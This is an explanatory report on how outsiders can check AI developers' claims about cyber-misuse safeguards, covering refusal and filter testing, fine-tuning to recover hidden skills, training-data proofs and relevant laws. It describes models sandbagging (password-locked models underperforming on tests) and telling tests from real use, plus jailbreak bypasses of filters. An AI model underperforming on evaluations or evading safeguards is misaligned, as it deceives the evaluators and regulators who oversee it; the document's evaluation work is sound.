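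Published cases are a poor guide to how often each safeguard works. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a closed model for hacking. Refusals and filters stop 900 of them, and those attempts produce no case to report. Monitoring catches 60 of the remaining 100. The developer then knows of 60 serious cases, and in all of them refusals and filters failed and monitoring succeeded. If it publishes them, a reader might conclude that refusals and filters never work and that monitoring always does, when the true success rates are 90% and 60%.

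Developers see some of the requests they block, but they can't tell how many of the senders were attackers or how many went elsewhere. A count of banned accounts can overstate the number of attackers, because one person can open several accounts. Bans may also rise because detection has improved, even if misuse has not increased.

Each developer sees only the activity on its own platform. An attacker might plan an operation with Claude, write the exploit with an open model and sort the stolen data with another tool, and Anthropic would see only the planning. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid being watched. If so, Anthropic's cases overrepresent attackers who were careless or badly needed Claude's abilities.

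Victims and investigators can sometimes fill the gap, but they see the attack and not the model behind it. Attacks that use fast, noisy frameworks are easier to recognise as AI-assisted than those where someone quietly asks a model for advice, so the rise the NCSC saw may include only the most conspicuous uses. Sophos, which investigates break-ins for its customers, thinks AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security company can prove. In one case it could show that the attackers had used AI only because they had left their development framework on a device Sophos could examine.

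## What outsiders can verify

Outsiders can't learn much from published attack cases about how often a company's safeguards work, so they have to test the safeguards themselves or trust the company's account. A developer may claim that the model cannot carry out a dangerous request, that it declines to, or that a filter blocks the request, and each claim needs a separate test.

| Claim | What would refute it | Who can run the test | How long a pass stays valid |
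|---|---|---|---|
| "The model cannot do this" | One success, with any tools or further training | Anyone, if the weights are open. Otherwise the developer and testers it allows to retrain the model | Until better tools or cheaper retraining appear |
| "The model declines to do this" | A prompt that gets harmful help with the filters off | Anyone, if the weights are open. Otherwise the developer and testers for whom it switches the filters off | Until the developer updates the model or someone finds a new jailbreak |
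| "The filter blocks this" | A harmful exchange that gets through the live system | Any customer, but only chosen testers see more than the final result | Until the filter changes, perhaps the next day |

### Why a failed test does not prove inability

One working exploit proves that a model can write exploits, but failure on a limited set of tasks doesn't rule out that ability. In July 2026, Kimi K3 achieved full code execution on none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. A model with a true success rate of 7% on such tasks would still fail all 41 about one time in 20 (0.93^41 ≈ 0.05). Someone who tried K3 on 100 similar flaws might therefore still get about seven exploits.

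Test conditions can affect results even more than luck does. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI, cites findings from two groups that evaluate advanced models. Apollo Research observed that models which fail without tools often succeed with a better set-up, and METR found that on some agent tasks the set-up made a much larger difference than the model version. In the K3 assessment, UK AISI / CAISI limited each attempt on the simulated company network to 100 million tokens, but a well-funded attacker could pay for more.

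A model can also perform below its ability on a test. Researchers study this by training "password-locked" models to perform badly unless the prompt contains a particular phrase. A tester without the password would conclude that the model lacks the skill. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that behavioural tests show the least a model can do, and show the most only if the model performs as well as it can. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

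### Why retraining is the stronger test

Adversarial fine-tuning gives better evidence. The tester trains the model further on the supposedly missing skill and measures how much training it takes to reach a given level. A hidden skill should come back with less training than the model would need to learn a missing one. The test also imitates what someone with the model's weights could do.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison that recommended fine-tuning for bringing out hidden skills. The paper's technique, which changes a model's internal activity as it runs, matched fine-tuning on password-locked models and used fewer resources. But a setting that worked for one way of hiding a skill did not work for another, so a tester who used only this technique could miss a hidden skill.

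The most useful result of a fine-tuning test is the minimum amount of training needed to restore a skill, such as the roughly 10,000 steps, or $50 of computing, in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. People can compare the data and money required with an attacker's means. The result doesn't prove that the skill is absent, because another tester might have better training examples, and the cost of computing may fall.

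Developers don't always give enough detail for that comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits one company for including fine-tuning in its tests but notes that the company could have specified how much computing power it used. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether the test resembled a serious attack or a brief attempt.

Moonshot has published neither its exploit benchmark nor the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It also doesn't say in its launch post whether fine-tuning restores the skill the model lost when security material was removed from that data. Outsiders can test this by fine-tuning the public weights, but a model of that size needs far more hardware than most research groups have. They also don't have the version Moonshot trained with the security material included, so they couldn't easily tell a recovered skill from a newly learned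 one.

Moonshot claims only to have reduced K3.1 Pro's exploit skill, and Maier points out that outsiders can't check the comparison behind that claim.

### Proof of training data

Anthropic says it avoided cyber tasks when it trained Claude Opus 5, and Moonshot says it removed security material from the later stages of Kimi's training. Tests of the finished models are poorly suited to confirming either claim, because both concern how the models were trained. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that inspecting a model cannot reliably show whether a developer trained it on a specific record. The developer therefore has to produce the evidence during training.

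*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines "Proof-of-Training-Data" as any procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier of what data produced a set of weights. A model briefly fits an example unusually well after training on it, so in one of the paper's methods the verifier looks for this effect to check whether the example was part of training.

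According to *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), that method does not reliably detect data that a developer secretly added. Secret additions are the main worry here, because a developer might claim to have left out attack material and train on it anyway. In Liu and Sharma's own system, a program on the developer's machines logs each update of the weights. It records fingerprints of the weights before and after the update, along with a hash of the training data (a short code computed from it). The program signs each entry and links it to the previous one, which makes later changes to the log detectable. It also repeats a random 1% of the updates to check that the recorded data produces the recorded change.

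If a developer falsified 300 updates, the repeats alone would have about a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99^300). With ten false updates, the chance would be about 10%. Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 is about 1,400 times larger than the largest of these. At 2 billion parameters, the system made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory.

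The system lets a verifier check whether the developer used a particular text. Checking that a developer left out *all* security material is much harder, because the verifier would need a list of everything that counts, and a reworded version of a listed document would have a different hash. A verifier with the full dataset could search it with a classifier, but developers seldom share their datasets. Liu and Sharma also assume that the developer can't tamper with the logging program, although it runs on the developer's own machines.

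Zero-knowledge proofs would reduce the need for that kind of trust. They show cryptographically that a computation followed stated steps while keeping the private inputs hidden. Anyone can check a proof quickly, but producing one is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At three minutes each, proving 10,000 steps would take about three weeks.

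In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang wrote that regulators had no technical means of checking developers' claims about large training runs. They propose that the developer commit to a dataset before training starts, and that an auditor's device record the traffic between the developer's computers. The auditor then picks steps at random for the developer to prove. The design could also cover claims about data filters. They estimate that it would add 2% to 10% to the developer's cost for a $100 million training run, and that a working demonstration is about 36 months away.

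The proposal doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) had identified reinforcement learning as a gap in Choi and colleagues' method, because the developer doesn't know all the data before training starts. The cyber tasks that Anthropic left out would be reinforcement learning exercises, and Kimi K3 is a mixture of experts. Outsiders may therefore be able to check claims about filtering pretraining data some years before they can check what Anthropic and Moonshot say they did.

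Even perfect proof of what data a model was trained on wouldn't show that the model is safe, since Opus 5 became good at exploits without being trained on cyber tasks. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes how a developer can prove how well a finished model with fixed weights does on chosen texts, without revealing the weights. Xia and colleagues report that proving most of the computation for a 512-token text takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. In principle, an auditor could use such proofs to check how badly a closed model predicts security texts. Rathi and Radford used the same measure, prediction of texts in the filtered subject, to test data filtering for medicine. But a model that is bad at predicting articles about hacking may still be able to hack.

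### Telling a refusal from a block

Outsiders can disprove the claim that a model always refuses harmful requests by finding a single prompt that gets harmful help. Any customer of a closed model can look for such a prompt, but the customer is testing the model and its filters together and often can't tell which of them stopped a request.

Outsiders need a version of a model with the filters off to test its refusals on their own. SecureBio used such a version to find the weak refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra.

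When a closed model passes a refusal test, the result applies only to the version tested, because an update can change the model's refusals. A downloaded model's refusals don't change unless someone modifies it, so researchers can repeat a test whenever they like. But an attacker can modify it too, so a good refusal score for an open model mostly indicates how well it resists casual misuse.

### Testing a filter from outside

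Outsiders can disprove the claim that a filter blocks all harmful exchanges by getting a single one through the live system, but it is hard to agree on what counts as harmful. After the June 2026 bypass of Fable 5, outsiders could compare the output with what weaker models produce, but they couldn't see where Anthropic had set its safety margin.

Customers can generally see only whether a request was blocked, and those who test the filter by repeatedly sending harmful requests may lose their accounts. Invited testers can learn more, though developers usually limit their access, information and time. The filter may also change after either group tests it. When the government lifted the export controls on Fable 5, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it remained unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy officials.

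Anthropic described the new classifier in its own post that day. It added that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is encouraging, but the post doesn't give the test scores or how long the tests took. Developers could make such results easier to use by numbering each version of a filter and announcing changes, so that testers know when an earlier pass no longer applies.

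A zero-knowledge proof could in theory show that a particular filter had checked each exchange. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single pass through a model of 13 billion parameters takes nearly 15 minutes, far too slow for a chatbot. A probe is much smaller, but it takes the main model's internal activity as input, so a complete proof would presumably have to cover the main model too.

### What Anthropic promised the US government

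In the same post, Anthropic promised to give designated government partners early access to a model and its safeguards before broadly releasing any model that "materially advance[s] the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. The partners can test the model's capabilities and, separately, how well its safeguards hold, with help from Anthropic's technical staff. Anthropic also promised to notify officials of serious jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response so that they can test those too.

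That is much better access than the public has, but the condition about advancing the frontier could exclude important models. Anthropic says Opus 5 doesn't advance the frontier in risky dual-use skills, so a similar model might not qualify. (AISI did test Opus 5.)

The arrangement is also voluntary, as is the government's national security testing of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in general, according to CyberScoop. Officials don't have to publish what they find. In November 2026, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration would not disclose details of its testing arrangements. The government may therefore know which safeguard provides most of the protection when outsiders do not.

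### AISI's guidance on judging safeguards

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps for a developer:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must withstand.
2. List the safeguards and describe them.
3. Gather evidence that they work, with outsiders either running tests or reviewing the results.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear.
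5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and explain why.

A developer that followed these steps would have to tell its reviewers what it relies on, though it could withhold commercially sensitive details from some of them. AISI sees value in publishing the final explanation, with redactions if necessary. The guidance doesn't cover protecting the weights from theft.

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes how to turn test results into an estimate of risk. Testers measure how much effort it takes to bypass the safeguards, and the developer estimates how many attackers would make that effort. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model without safeguards. If bypassing the safeguards takes 40 hours and only 50 of those people would persist that long, the safeguards prevent 95% of the misuse. If someone then publishes a bypass that takes one hour, and 600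 people would spend an hour, the safeguards prevent only 40%.

In AISI's example, the developer keeps measuring the risk after release, perhaps through a bounty for jailbreaks, and strengthens the safeguards or restricts the model if the risk rises too far. The estimate of how persistent attackers will be is the least reliable part, because persistence is much harder to measure than the hours testers spend.

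### Open weights and closed models

Open weights make most tests easier. Anyone with enough hardware can test or retrain the model and publish the results, and another group can check them on identical weights a year later. Tests through an online service are a little less certain because, as Xia and colleagues point out, the provider could serve a smaller or more compressed model than it advertises. AISI used such a service for its December test of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

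However, open weights don't reveal the training data. Even Liu and Sharma's system can't detect a false claim to have withheld data unless the developer opens up its training as well as its weights. If outsiders can reach a model only through the developer's servers, the system can't check its training data at all.

Independent tests of an open model may also come too late to affect its release. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of K3 four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, but the model's hosting setup limited which tests they could run. The developer of a closed model can still act on a bad result after launch, but only the developer and its chosen testers can examine the whole system.

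Giving testers deeper access to closed models creates risks, since anyone who can see the weights or the filter's design could leak them. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, consulted 39 experts to work out which risks come with each kind of access. Software may reduce these risks. Lawfare describes a demonstration by Anthropic, AISI and the nonprofit OpenMined that used code both sides could inspect. Such code could let a tester get the answer to an agreed question about a model without seeing anything else.

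### What the law requires

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, who note that most such efforts are voluntary. A few laws now make parts of them compulsory:

| Law | Main duties for the developers it covers |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
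| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
| The EU's AI Act | Publish a summary of training content. For models with "systemic risk", also test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents |

The New York law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audits as the first that any US state has required of these companies. In Europe, the amount of computing used to train a model helps determine whether it counts as having systemic risk, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that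 enforcing that threshold relies on developers' own reports.

None of these laws clearly requires a developer to tell the public which safeguard it relies on. A framework has to describe how the company reduces serious risks, but a general statement that it combines training with filters could be enough. SB 53 also lets companies redact trade secrets and security details. Incident reports mainly cover serious harm, so they would probably omit a bypass that produced only routine defensive work, as Anthropic says Amazon's did. The EU's summary of training content comes closest to disclosing data filtering, but it describes broad data sources and is unlikely to show whether a developer removed text about exploits.

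The laws may do more to discourage false claims. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. A company could therefore face a penalty for falsely saying it had kept attack material out of training, if the claim concerned such a risk. Outsiders would have trouble discovering the lie, but employees who prepared the data would know, so whistleblower protections are unusually valuable for training-time safeguards.

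Audits have the best chance of showing how much each safeguard contributes, provided that auditors can see training records and test the system with its filters on and off. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects developers to give outside evaluators appropriate access but leaves unclear what that means in practice. Lawmakers could learn most of what each safeguard contributes by requiring three scores on the same cyber test: one for the model with its refusals and filters disabled, one with only its refusals active, and one for the complete system. A developer that says it held back cyber training would need to add a fourth score, from a version trained without that restraint, as Moonshot did voluntarily.
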